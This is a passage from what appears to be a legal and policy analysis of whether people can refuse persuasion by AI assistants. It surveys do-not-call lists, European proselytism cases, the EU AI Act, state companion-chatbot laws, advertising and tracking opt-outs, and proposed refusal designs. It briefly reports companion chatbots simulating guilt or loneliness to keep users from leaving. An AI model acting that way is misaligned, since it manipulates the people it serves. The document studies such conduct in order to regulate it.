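In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld the national do-not-call list. The court gave four main reasons. The list restricted only commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. It applied to calls that intruded on the home. Individuals chose whether to register, much like putting up a "No Solicitation" sign. And it blocked a significant number of the calls that caused the problem. The judges called the list "opt-in" because people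 have to sign up for it, but it works as an opt-out from calls, since companies may call anyone who has not registered.

The agencies had first required people to refuse each company separately, but found that there were too many companies to refuse and that many ignored the requests. A voter who had to tell each chatbot and assistant not to argue might have the same trouble.

The Tenth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether the list could lawfully cover political calls, so its ruling is weak precedent for blocking a chatbot that campaigns for the school measure. The list also has an exception that lets a company call existing customers for 18 months after their last transaction, unless they tell it to stop. Since most people who use an assistant have a current relationship with its provider, a national list for refusing AI persuasion would achieve little if it had the same exception.

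Calls in an AI-generated voice are subject to a stricter rule. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so a caller generally needs consent before using one to ring a mobile phone, even for a political call. Because the rule depends on the voice, it is much easier to apply than one that depends on whether the call is persuasive, but it doesn't cover typed conversations.

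### A guest who starts campaigning

In the American cases, courts protect people most strongly when they are at home and have themselves chosen to refuse the speech. Letting individuals choose keeps the government from deciding which ideas they should hear. The home matters partly because people have a special claim to peace there, and partly because they can't easily leave to avoid the speech, as they usually can in a park.

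A voter's location is a poor guide to whether they can escape an assistant's argument. A voter on the sofa may be able to close the chat window, while one on a train may be relying on the assistant to meet the ballot deadline. The cases protect householders from uninvited callers, but offer little guidance on an assistant that the voter asked to explain the ballot and that then started campaigning. Douglas's distinction between people present by choice and those present by necessity would suit assistants better, but he was in the minority.

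### Freedom of thought and the Greek officers

European human-rights law puts less weight on whether the listener is at home. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may sometimes limit how people act on their beliefs, but they may never interfere with people's freedom to hold them. A United Nations treaty has a similar provision. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, reported that freedom of thought includes a right not to have one's thoughts impermissibly altered.

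The word "impermissibly" matters a great deal because freedom of thought is protected absolutely, so no reason can justify interfering with it. If every successful argument counted as interference, states would have to stop most teaching and conversation. Courts therefore have good reason to reserve this protection for things like coercion and indoctrination, and a chatbot that gives sound reasons for fixing a roof clearly does neither.

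The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with persuasion most directly in two cases about religion. Greece had made proselytism a crime, and its police had arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, more than 60 times. In 1986 he and his wife called on a woman in Crete whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. The husband told the police, and a Greek court convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism.

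In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion by convicting him of proselytism. The court said that this freedom includes trying to convince other people, since otherwise the freedom to change one's religion would mean little. States could still punish improper proselytism, such as offering people material advantages to join a church or putting pressure on people in distress or need. But the Greek courts had not shown that Kokkinakis had used improper methods.

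Judge Nicolas Valticos dissented, partly because of the gap in skill between Kokkinakis and the cantor's wife. He described him as a specialist in conversion and her as a naive woman and an ideal victim. The majority evidently did not think that skill made persuasion improper.

Unequal power mattered in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998). Greek courts had convicted three Pentecostal air force officers for trying to convert airmen serving under them and some civilians. The Strasbourg court accepted the convictions for approaching the airmen, but not those for approaching the civilians. It reasoned that a subordinate may find it hard to rebuff a superior or to withdraw from a conversation the superior has started, so what would be a harmless exchange of ideas between civilians can become harassment or undue pressure. One of the civilians was distressed because her marriage was breaking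 down, but the judges noted that she had eventually been able to cut her ties with the church.

An AI system has no rank, so this reasoning does not extend to every system that argues better than its user. The airmen could not easily leave, whereas most people using an assistant can. An employee whose company makes them discuss their pension with an AI adviser may not be able to, especially if they suspect that a manager will read the transcript. Someone applying for benefits may also feel unable to leave a conversation with an agency's chatbot. In such cases the organisation behind the system holds the power, and the reasoning about the officers applies well.

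AI companions are a harder case. Someone who relies on one for company may find it as difficult to end a conversation as the airmen did, though out of attachment rather than fear. The 1993 judgment's reference to people in distress or need could apply to them. But the court's treatment of the woman with the failing marriage suggests that it would want evidence of actual pressure before accepting that a lonely person was unable to refuse.

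Both judgments concern when a state may punish someone for persuading others. Neither requires a state to impose such punishment or gives an unwilling listener a claim against the persuader.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions also hold:

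1. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related provision bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

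An honest argument for the school measure would easily be lawful. The European Commission's guidelines say that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and a fair, open argument is the obvious example. Some manipulation would also be lawful. A companion app that uses a false hint to keep someone online for another 80 seconds deceives them but hardly causes significant harm. The ban also does not depend on what the person wants, so an otherwise lawful argument stays lawful even if a voter refuses to hear it.

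Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider does not have to say that the chatbot is trying to persuade anyone, or on whose behalf. The Act therefore requires only the kind of label that did little to reduce persuasion in the British experiment on chatbot transparency.

The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties would make a campaign's chatbot easier to inspect but would not let a voter stop it from arguing.

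Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation on political advertising has required campaigns to get a person's explicit consent before using their personal data to target online political advertisements at them. This lets people refuse profiling but not generic arguments, which were nearly as persuasive as personalized ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### State laws on bots and companions

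California's bot law makes it unlawful to mislead people about whether they are talking to a bot to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only to someone who intends to deceive, and clearly disclosing the bot is enough to avoid liability. A Utah law requires companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks, but it doesn't give the customer a right to make the AI stop selling.

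Utah has gone further with mental health chatbots, which must label any advertisement as one and may not use what the user has typed to choose or tailor it. Users get this protection without having to refuse anything, but it still allows a generic sales pitch.

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and these laws are mainly about safety. In New York, a companion chatbot must tell users at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Both states require procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide.

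Washington's law comes closest to protecting a refusal. It requires companies to prevent companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to end the conversation, much like the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded. But the protection doesn't extend to adults, and the law less clearly covers a chatbot's hints that it has one more thing to say.

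| Law | Applies from | Can a person use it to refuse persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No, it bans some methods whatever the person wants |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure | August 2026 | No, it only informs them |
| California bot law | July 2019 | No, it only informs them |
| Utah disclosure law | May 2024 | No, it only informs those who ask |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | May 2025 | No, it bans tailored advertising for everyone |
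| New York companion law | November 2025 | No, it mainly informs them |
| California companion law | January 2026 | No, it mainly informs them |
| Washington companion law | January 2027 | Partly, when a minor wants to end a conversation |

Telling people that they are talking to an AI helps them use their freedom to ignore it. But none of these laws lets an adult keep using an assistant and require its provider to stop it from arguing.

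### The free speech objection

A law that did so would restrict what AI systems can say. In the United States, the objection to such a law would run roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects attempts to persuade people, including people who dislike the message.
2. A right to decline persuasion would restrict an AI system's output because of what it says, and courts usually strike down such restrictions unless they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.
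3. Therefore a law creating the right would probably be unconstitutional.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) supports this argument. Vermont had barred drug companies from using records of what a doctor prescribed to market drugs to that doctor, unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law and said that a state may not silence speech for being "too persuasive". The ruling counts against any law whose stated purpose is to protect people from AI that argues too well.

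But the Court pointed out that doctors could decline to meet the companies' sales representatives. It objected to Vermont burdening the companies' speech, not to doctors refusing to listen. The law also let others, such as researchers, use the same records, so it seemed to target one side's message. A rule that let people refuse an AI system's arguments on every side of a question would be less open to that criticism.

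The objection also assumes that AI output counts as speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should usually protect it. An AI program has no rights of its own, but the company that built it may be communicating through it, and users have a right to receive information and to produce speech with AI's help.

A mother sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court resolved the question in that case.

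The objection is much weaker if a company has to rely on its users' right to listen. A user who has told the assistant not to argue does not want to exercise that right, and it would be odd for the company to invoke it against them. The objection is stronger when people outside the company have told the system what to argue. The parents campaigning for the school measure have their own message, and a court would probably treat their chatbot much like their leaflets. Doubts about whether AI output is speech are therefore least useful against deliberate political persuasion.

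The Supreme Court's ruling on unwanted mail offers a better reply for those cases. The Court upheld the law because the householder made the choice. That reasoning would support letting people block a campaign's chatbot altogether. It would give less support to a law that let them block only arguments about ballot measures, because the legislature would have chosen the subject. Legislators would have more room to regulate AI sales pitches, since commercial speech has less protection.

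A law creating this right would also need a carefully chosen default. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to write in before the Post Office would deliver foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda. Requiring users to ask for political argument before an assistant could offer any would look somewhat similar. Supporters could answer that asking an assistant is much easier than writing to the government and doesn't put anyone's name on an official list. An opt-out, which would let the assistant offer arguments until the user declined them, would still be safer in court.

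The European Convention also protects free expression, but lets governments restrict it where necessary and proportionate, including to protect the rights of others. European courts would probably be more willing to weigh the listener's wishes against the speaker's, particularly where the listener could not easily leave.

An American legislature would have the most freedom to regulate the county's own election chatbot, because the First Amendment does not stop a state from controlling what its counties say. Many states already forbid public bodies to spend public money campaigning for a ballot measure. If the same rule applied to the chatbot, the voter would not hear the county's case for the roof and could get the deadline without having to refuse anything.

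## How opt-outs from marketing, tracking and personalised feeds have worked

No law lets an adult make an AI assistant stop trying to persuade them, but people have opted out of sales calls, online tracking and personalised feeds for years. Some of these opt-outs have worked fairly well, and others have done almost nothing. Although they weren't designed for persuasive chatbots, they show who opts out and how companies respond when opt-outs cost them money.

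### Lists of people who do not want calls

Robinson lists, named after the shipwrecked Robinson Crusoe, record people who don't want marketing by post, phone or email. Belgium, Spain, Sweden and several other countries have them.

Britain has separate opt-out lists for post and phone. Companies respect the Mailing Preference Service because of an industry code. The Telephone Preference Service has legal force, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, can fine a company that makes live marketing calls to listed numbers without permission. The ICO treats political campaigning as marketing, so a British party would also have to check the list before phoning voters about a school.

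Political campaigns in the United States don't have to follow the National Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs. The registry had 258.5 million active numbers on 30 September 2025, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). That is about three numbers for every four Americans, although some people register more than one. Registration is free, doesn't expire, and covers every company that sells by phone. Sellers must remove newly registered numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days.

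It is harder to say how many calls the registry prevents, because nobody can count the calls that companies would have made without it. The FTC received 2.62 million complaints in fiscal 2025, a quarter more than the 2.09 million of the year before but far fewer than the 5.01 million of 2021. The FTC describes the drop since 2021 as a 48% fall in unwanted calls, but the figures count complaints, and some people may have stopped reporting the calls.

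About 1.6 million of the 2025 complaints, or 61%, were about robocalls. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) notes that complaints about illegal robocalls are still well below their 2017 peak. A sales robocall is illegal even to an unregistered number unless the person has agreed in writing, so most of the complaints are about callers who ignore a stricter, opt-in rule. These callers are often fraudsters who are hard to trace, and a registry can't do much about them. A right to decline AI persuasion would probably have the same weakness. Companies with a reputation to protect would mostly comply, but the persuaders people most wanted to avoid might not.

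Exempt organisations, including campaigns, charities and pollsters, can download the full registry for free (TCPAWorld, *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees*, 2026), but only 500 to 700 of them accessed it each year from 2021 to 2025. The FTC's breakdown of complaints by topic omits political calls, so it can't show how many registered people object to them. Congress would face legal risk if it removed the exemption, since the court that upheld the registry did so partly because it covered only commercial speech.

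The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) consent rule for AI-generated voices partly fills this gap, since it also applies to campaigns that call mobile phones. But a campaign may call landlines with an artificial voice up to three times in 30 days without consent. The rule has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that trial judges don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the law. And a campaign can avoid the rule by having its AI send texts, as Parsi's did in West Virginia.

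### Asking websites not to track

In 2010 the FTC backed a version of Do Not Call for the web. Browser makers added a setting called Do Not Track, which sent websites a signal with each page request that the user did not want companies to track them across sites.

Websites received the Do Not Track signal, but hardly any acted on it. No law required them to. Several bills in Congress would have, including one in 2011 and another in 2019, but none passed. California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a website could comply by stating that it ignored it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, gave up trying to standardise Do Not Track in 2018 because too few companies supported it.

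The parties also disagreed about defaults. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer in 2012, advertising groups said they would not honour a preference that users had not expressed themselves. The objection served the advertisers' interests, but it had merit, because a signal that is on for everyone doesn't show that a particular person has refused anything. The same problem would arise if a phone maker shipped its phones with "no AI persuasion" switched on, because a campaign couldn't tell whether the owner had chosen the setting.

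In 2019 Apple removed Safari's setting for asking websites not to track the user. So few people had switched it on that trackers could use the signal to help recognise them, which made them slightly easier to track.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track. But about a dozen US states, including California, require companies covered by their privacy laws to treat this kind of signal as a legal request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general that it had sold customers' data and failed to act on the signal. From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to include such a setting.

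The request covers less than "do not track" suggests. It tells a company not to sell a person's data or share it for targeted advertising elsewhere, but the company can still use what the person does on its own website. This is a large gap for AI assistants, because the company that runs one already has the conversation. If a voter tells the assistant that their daughter attends a school with a leaking roof, the assistant can build an argument around that fact without the company selling or sharing it.

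### Apple's permission prompt

Until 2021, iPhone owners who did not want advertisers to track them across apps had to find a switch in the settings menu, and most never used it. In April of that year, Apple began requiring every app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of how many people agreed ranged from about a quarter to nearly half, depending on how analysts counted those who had turned off permission requests altogether. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

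People could refuse much the same thing before and after Apple's change, but apps now had to ask for permission, whereas previously users had to find out how to opt out. The change illustrates well how much the default matters, but it doesn't isolate the default's effect, because Apple also chose the prompt's wording. People might have agreed more often if the prompt had asked whether they wanted relevant advertisements instead of whether an app could "track" them.

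Apple could also enforce the refusal itself by withholding the phone's advertising identifier from any app that lacked permission to track the user. But some apps found other ways to recognise a phone, such as combining details of its settings and hardware. Apple forbids this but finds it harder to detect.

A private company that enforces a refusal can have a conflict of interest, as Apple does because it also sells advertising. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it had applied its tracking prompt, partly because the rules were harder on other companies' apps than on its own. A phone maker that screened out persuasion by other companies' assistants might be tempted to treat its own more leniently.

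### An absolute right to object

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to object to certain uses of their data. A company can often argue that its reasons outweigh the objection, but the right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so the company must stop using the person's data for that purpose. Britain kept this right after leaving the EU.

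Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, used her right to object to direct marketing to challenge Facebook's targeted advertising. According to Computer Weekly, Facebook was showing her a stream of advertisements about babies and motherhood before she had told her family and friends that she was pregnant. She sued after Meta, Facebook's owner, refused to stop targeting her. Meta argued that its advertisements were not direct marketing because advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people, not individuals.

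The regulator, the ICO, intervened on O'Carroll's side. Its summary of its position, *O'Carroll v Meta*, defined direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals by any means, and concluded that Meta's targeted advertising qualified. This seems right because, although an advertiser may choose a group, Meta uses each person's data to decide whether that person sees the advertisement.

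The two sides settled in March 2025, shortly before trial, so no judge ruled on the question. According to the agreed statement in Information Rights and Wrongs' *O'Carroll v Meta*, Meta promised not to show O'Carroll direct marketing advertisements on Facebook or use her data for them. The promise covered only her, but the ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) explains that others in Britain can make the same objection and complain if a company ignores it. The ICO did not formally find that Meta had broken the law.

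Meta responded to the settlement by saying it might charge British users who didn't want advertisements. Later that year it introduced a subscription, from £2.99 a month.

The right to object could help the voter if a company used their data to target them with paid political messages. It would not stop generic messages, since the right concerns the use of personal data. It would also have little effect if an assistant argued for the school measure but nobody had paid for or planned the argument, because that is hard to call marketing.

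### Paying to refuse

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription to see no ads. In April 2025 the European Commission found that this breached the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, and fined Meta €200 million for not offering a version that used less personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert.

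Meta's defence of the subscription has some merit. Advertising pays for Meta's services, so people who refuse it leave other users to cover the cost. But the Commission would still have let Meta fund a free service with less personalised advertisements, which advertisers also pay for, though not as much.

Meta added a free option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, then revised it under pressure from the European Commission. The latest version appeared in January 2026. The Commission (2025) described it as giving users an effective choice. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, is much more critical.

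BEUC mainly complains about small details of the screens. Users first choose between paying and seeing advertisements, and only those who choose advertisements learn that a less personalised version exists. Those who choose this version may have their browsing interrupted by advertising breaks, which BEUC points out are unrelated to having less data. Meta also warns them that the advertisements will be less related to their interests. The new screens carry over each person's previous setting, which for most people is probably full personalisation.

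The previous version was worse. After users chose between paying and seeing advertisements, Meta showed them a screen saying they were "all set", although they still had a choice to make about their personal data. BEUC thinks the vast majority probably never reached that choice. It has no usage figures from Meta to confirm this, and it had campaigned against the scheme from the start, but it's hard to think of a good reason for the screen other than to stop people from going further.

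An AI assistant could make refusing persuasion similarly unattractive while still obeying a rule that required it to offer the choice. It might ask whether the user wanted "helpful context" or "limited answers", or reply more slowly to people who had declined. If answers without advocacy cost extra, people with little money would be exposed to more advocacy.

### Feeds that forgot the refusal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and Instagram offered one, but it was not prominent, and the feed went back to profiled recommendations after the user closed the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, it sued in Amsterdam, asking for an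 urgent order before that October's parliamentary election.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the order, Meta had to make the option easy to reach and make the user's choice last, including after they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, sets out the court's reasoning:

1. Choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act.
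2. Moving to another part of the app, or reopening it, is not a deliberate decision to undo that choice.
3. Making people choose again and again tires them out and undermines their autonomy.
4. Therefore a choice that keeps resetting does not satisfy the law.

Meta argued that the order should apply only until the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to comply. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March.

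The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), given on 10 March, upheld the order. Meta no longer disputed in this appeal that it had broken the law, but said it would dispute this in full proceedings later. The court raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because it thought the lower figure gave Meta too little reason to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The new maximum is roughly Meta's worldwide revenue for half an hour, and at €100,000 a day Meta would reach it after 100 days.

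The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that Instagram users would not realise a small downward arrow opened the feed without profiling. It thought most people knew what such an arrow meant. The group also objected that users lost some of the app's functions when they switched to that feed, but the court did not consider this because the group had not attached a claim to it. Companies can therefore still make the feed without profiling less pleasant to use, at least until someone brings a claim on that point.

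The ruling benefits only Dutch users and is provisional. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri also asks whether people will use the control now that it works properly. An opt-out that lasts is clearly better than one that resets, but it has no effect on people who never use it.

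The ruling's logic applies easily to assistants. A voter who tells an assistant not to argue about ballot measures does not withdraw that request by opening a new chat, but many assistants will not apply it there unless the user has saved it. To remember a refusal, the company has to store a fact about the person. Someone who wanted neither persuasion nor profiling would have to accept a little stored data to avoid repeating the refusal, just as people on the Do Not Call Registry have to give their phone numbers.

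### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October they were running in 89 countries, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). They appear in a labelled box below the answer on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes several ways to refuse advertisements or their personalisation. Users can turn off personalisation, after which ChatGPT chooses advertisements from the current conversation and basic details such as general location. They can avoid advertisements by paying for a more expensive plan, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages and no image generation. Free users who give up advertisements this way and run out of messages may see a banner offering more if they switch advertisements back on, so the offer comes when refusing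 is most inconvenient. Go subscribers would have to give up their paid plan to use the free option.

The default for ad personalisation in ChatGPT depends on where people live. Zoltan writes that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it, but OpenAI did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalised advertisements but not for those based on the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also reports that users will get a choice before personalised advertisements begin.

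The news site 404 Media bought two ChatGPT advertisements to see how the system worked. Its report, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), says advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. An advertiser can target the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matches, and can otherwise use the list only to exclude them. OpenAI says its personalisation switch covers other chats, advertising history and topics, but does not mention these lists, so a user can't easily tell whether the switch blocks this kind of targeting.

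OpenAI shares some data with partners to advertise ChatGPT on other websites. Users can refuse this in a separate settings menu, according to another OpenAI help page. A person who wanted to refuse every commercial use of their data would need to find both menus.

The voter probably wouldn't see an advertisement for the school measure in any of these settings. OpenAI does not accept political advertising and says it keeps other advertisements away from political conversations. It also says advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, although Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify this. But no advertising control will remove an argument for the roof from the answer itself.

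Meta shows no advertisements in its assistant but uses people's conversations with it to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 a chat about hiking, for example, could lead to advertisements for boots or posts about trails. People can adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to keep their chats from being used like this is not to use Meta AI at all, according to Fortune (2025). The policy does not apply in the EU or the UK (MacRumors, 2025).

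Meta says it does not use conversations about politics, health, religion and some other sensitive subjects to show advertisements. In that promise, Meta does not mention the posts and videos it recommends. A voter might therefore discuss school borrowing with Meta AI, see no advertisements about it, and still find more posts about it in their feed.

Other companies have different policies. Zoltan reports that Microsoft's Copilot shows advertisements but lets users turn personalisation on or off, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and Perplexity has phased them out. People therefore have some choice about advertising because they can switch assistants, but companies can change their policies.

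### When people refuse tracking in a chatbot

Even a setting that companies offer may do less than users expect. In May 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, tested nine assistants by asking health questions and varying their answers to the cookie banner. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active. Some of these services only look for software faults, so the figure does not measure how much advertising continued. But six of the nine websites passed on information about the conversation, such as its address or automatically generated title, and a title like "Coping with a new diabetes diagnosis" reveals what the user asked about.

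*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger group of chatbot platforms. Thirteen of the 25 sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and some also sent the user's own words.

Private chat modes seem to work much better. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots included outside services in ordinary use, and that some exposed the full text of conversations to those services. In private chats, it found no outside company receiving either the user's identity or the content. This is probably because a private mode changes how the product runs, while a cookie banner often controls only some of the code on the page.

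People can't tell from the chat window whether a refusal has worked. Researchers needed special software to find out which refusals worked, and even they could observe only what left the user's device. Checking whether a company uses a conversation internally, to target someone or to shape an argument, would need access to the company's systems.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What a person refuses | How | Who must comply | Who checks | What happened |
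|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Telephone Preference Service | Live marketing calls | Registers a number | Marketers, including parties | ICO | Binding, unlike the postal list |
| US Do Not Call Registry | Sales calls | Registers a number | Most telemarketers, but not campaigns | FTC, FCC and states | 258.5 million numbers, but fraudsters still call |
| Do Not Track | Tracking across websites | Browser setting | Nobody | Nobody | Most websites ignored it |
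| Global Privacy Control | Sale and sharing of data | Browser setting | Companies under some state laws | State regulators | Penalties for ignoring it |
| Apple's prompt | Tracking across apps | Answers no when asked | App makers | Apple | Many refused, and Meta lost revenue |
| GDPR right to object | Use of data for direct marketing | Tells the company | Companies using the data | Regulators and courts | Meta settled with O'Carroll |
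| EU Digital Markets Act | Full personalisation of advertisements | Chooses another version | Designated large platforms | European Commission | €200 million fine, then a disputed redesign |
| EU Digital Services Act | Profiled feeds | Switches feed | Very large platforms | Regulators and courts | Dutch court made the choice last |
| ChatGPT advertising controls | Personalisation or all advertisements | Settings or payment | OpenAI, under its own policy and privacy law | Mostly OpenAI | Free refusal brings tighter limits |
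| Meta AI chats | Use of chats for targeting | Stops using the assistant | No duty to offer a separate switch in most countries | Mostly Meta | No separate opt-out |

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are such similar signals that legal force explains much of the difference in their effects. It explains less about the other opt-outs. No law required Apple's prompt, but it had a large effect because Apple asked everyone and controlled access to the identifier. Meta was legally required to offer a feed without profiling, but the one it built switched off automatically.

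The effort needed to opt out matters too. Americans can add a phone number to the Do Not Call Registry once, and thousands of companies have to respect that choice. To refuse targeting by AI assistants, people have to learn each company's settings and check them again when the policy changes, much as Americans once had to refuse each telemarketer separately.

### How much persuasion is left without profiling

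Apart from the call lists, almost every opt-out in the table lets people refuse the use of their data. This is understandable, since advertising depends on data, which privacy law already covers. But withholding data is a poor way to refuse persuasion by a conversational AI, since personalisation added only 0.43 points on average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Suppose an AI system that has profiles of voters moves their opinions by 10 points on average. If voters refuse profiling and the system loses the average benefit of personalisation, it still moves them by about 9.6 points. Even if it loses a full point, the most that any method of personalisation added, 90% of the effect remains. Refusing contact with the system would remove all of its direct effect.

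A defender of data rights could fairly reply that the experiments measured only part of what profiling does. The researchers assigned people to conversations at random, whereas a campaign uses profiles to decide whom to approach and when. Suppose a campaign can hold 1,000 conversations. It might change 30 votes if it picks people at random, but 60 with the same arguments if profiles help it find undecided voters. Some people who refused profiling would then be less likely to hear from the campaign at all. Refusing would also help prevent the manipulation that Susser and colleagues describe, in which an advertiser finds people when they feel worst.

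This reply works better for campaigns that seek out voters than for assistants that voters consult. The person with the postal ballot has already asked the assistant about the measure, and if they have said they are undecided, the assistant doesn't need a profile to identify them as such.

The voter also couldn't sensibly refuse to let the assistant use the current conversation, since it can't answer a question it isn't allowed to read. Privacy rules can limit how long the company keeps the conversation and who else sees it. But they can't easily let the assistant use the voter's words to explain the ballot while stopping it from using them to argue for a yes vote, because the same sentence about a daughter's leaking classroom could serve either purpose.

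## Ways to make a refusal hold, and tests of them

Most existing opt-outs let people withhold their data, but a voter who does so can still encounter an excellent argument for the school measure that isn't personalized. There are at least five ways to extend a refusal to the argument itself: a refusal signal that software can read, a setting that makes an assistant inform without arguing, a guard assistant, a waiting period before anyone can withdraw a refusal, and a default that bars AI persuasion until someone opts in. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Wardens* that proposals for countering AI persuasion are rare. It is hard to find any proposal for two of these five designs.

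### How each design would work

A refusal signal would resemble Global Privacy Control, except that voters would use it to refuse persuasion by AI instead of the sale of their data. A voter would set it once in a browser or phone, which would attach it to every request to a website, search engine or assistant. The company receiving the request would have to instruct its AI not to try to persuade the voter. Incoming messages are harder to cover, because a campaign can text a voter without first receiving anything from the voter's phone. The campaign would have to look the number up in a register of people who have refused.

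The signal would also need separate settings for contact, profiling, argument and advice, because this voter would still like to hear about a mistake with the envelope.

There seems to be no well-known proposal for such a signal. The closest equivalent may be robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask automated programs not to copy their pages. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) points out that this file has no legal force, so companies can ignore it.

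With an informing setting on, the voter's own assistant would answer questions without making a recommendation. It would give arguments only if the voter asked for them, and then for every side. A separate model could check each draft answer and send it back for rewriting if any of it read like a case for one side. If the voter asked what a yes vote would do, the assistant would say only how much the district could borrow for school buildings and how it would repay the money.

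OpenAI's early rule against trying to change anyone's mind was close to this, though it applied to every user. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes a different version, in which assistants ask Socratic questions so that users reach their own judgements. But questions can steer people too. For example, asking "Where will the children go if the roof fails in January?" could push someone towards repairing the roof.

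A guard assistant would read each message or reply, estimate whether it was meant to change the voter's mind, and then block it, rewrite it or attach a warning. Barnes proposed filters like this in 2021. That year the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also imagined a future in which automated systems examine most messages before people read them and tell people what effect the sender intends. Several teams have since built guards that give warnings but don't block or rewrite anything.

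A waiting period would protect a refusal the voter had already made. If the voter asked to lift it, the system would record the request, keep the refusal in place for, say, three days, and then lift it only if the voter confirmed. Some gambling self-exclusion schemes work similarly, since people who have barred themselves from betting can't cancel the bar on impulse. Proposals to use a waiting period for AI persuasion are hard to find.

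Under an opt-in default, the voter would not have to do anything to refuse persuasion. AI systems could answer questions but could not argue for a position until the user agreed, perhaps just by asking to hear the case. The closest proposal is Imagining the Digital Future's suggested ban, which has opt-in exceptions for medicine, health and education.

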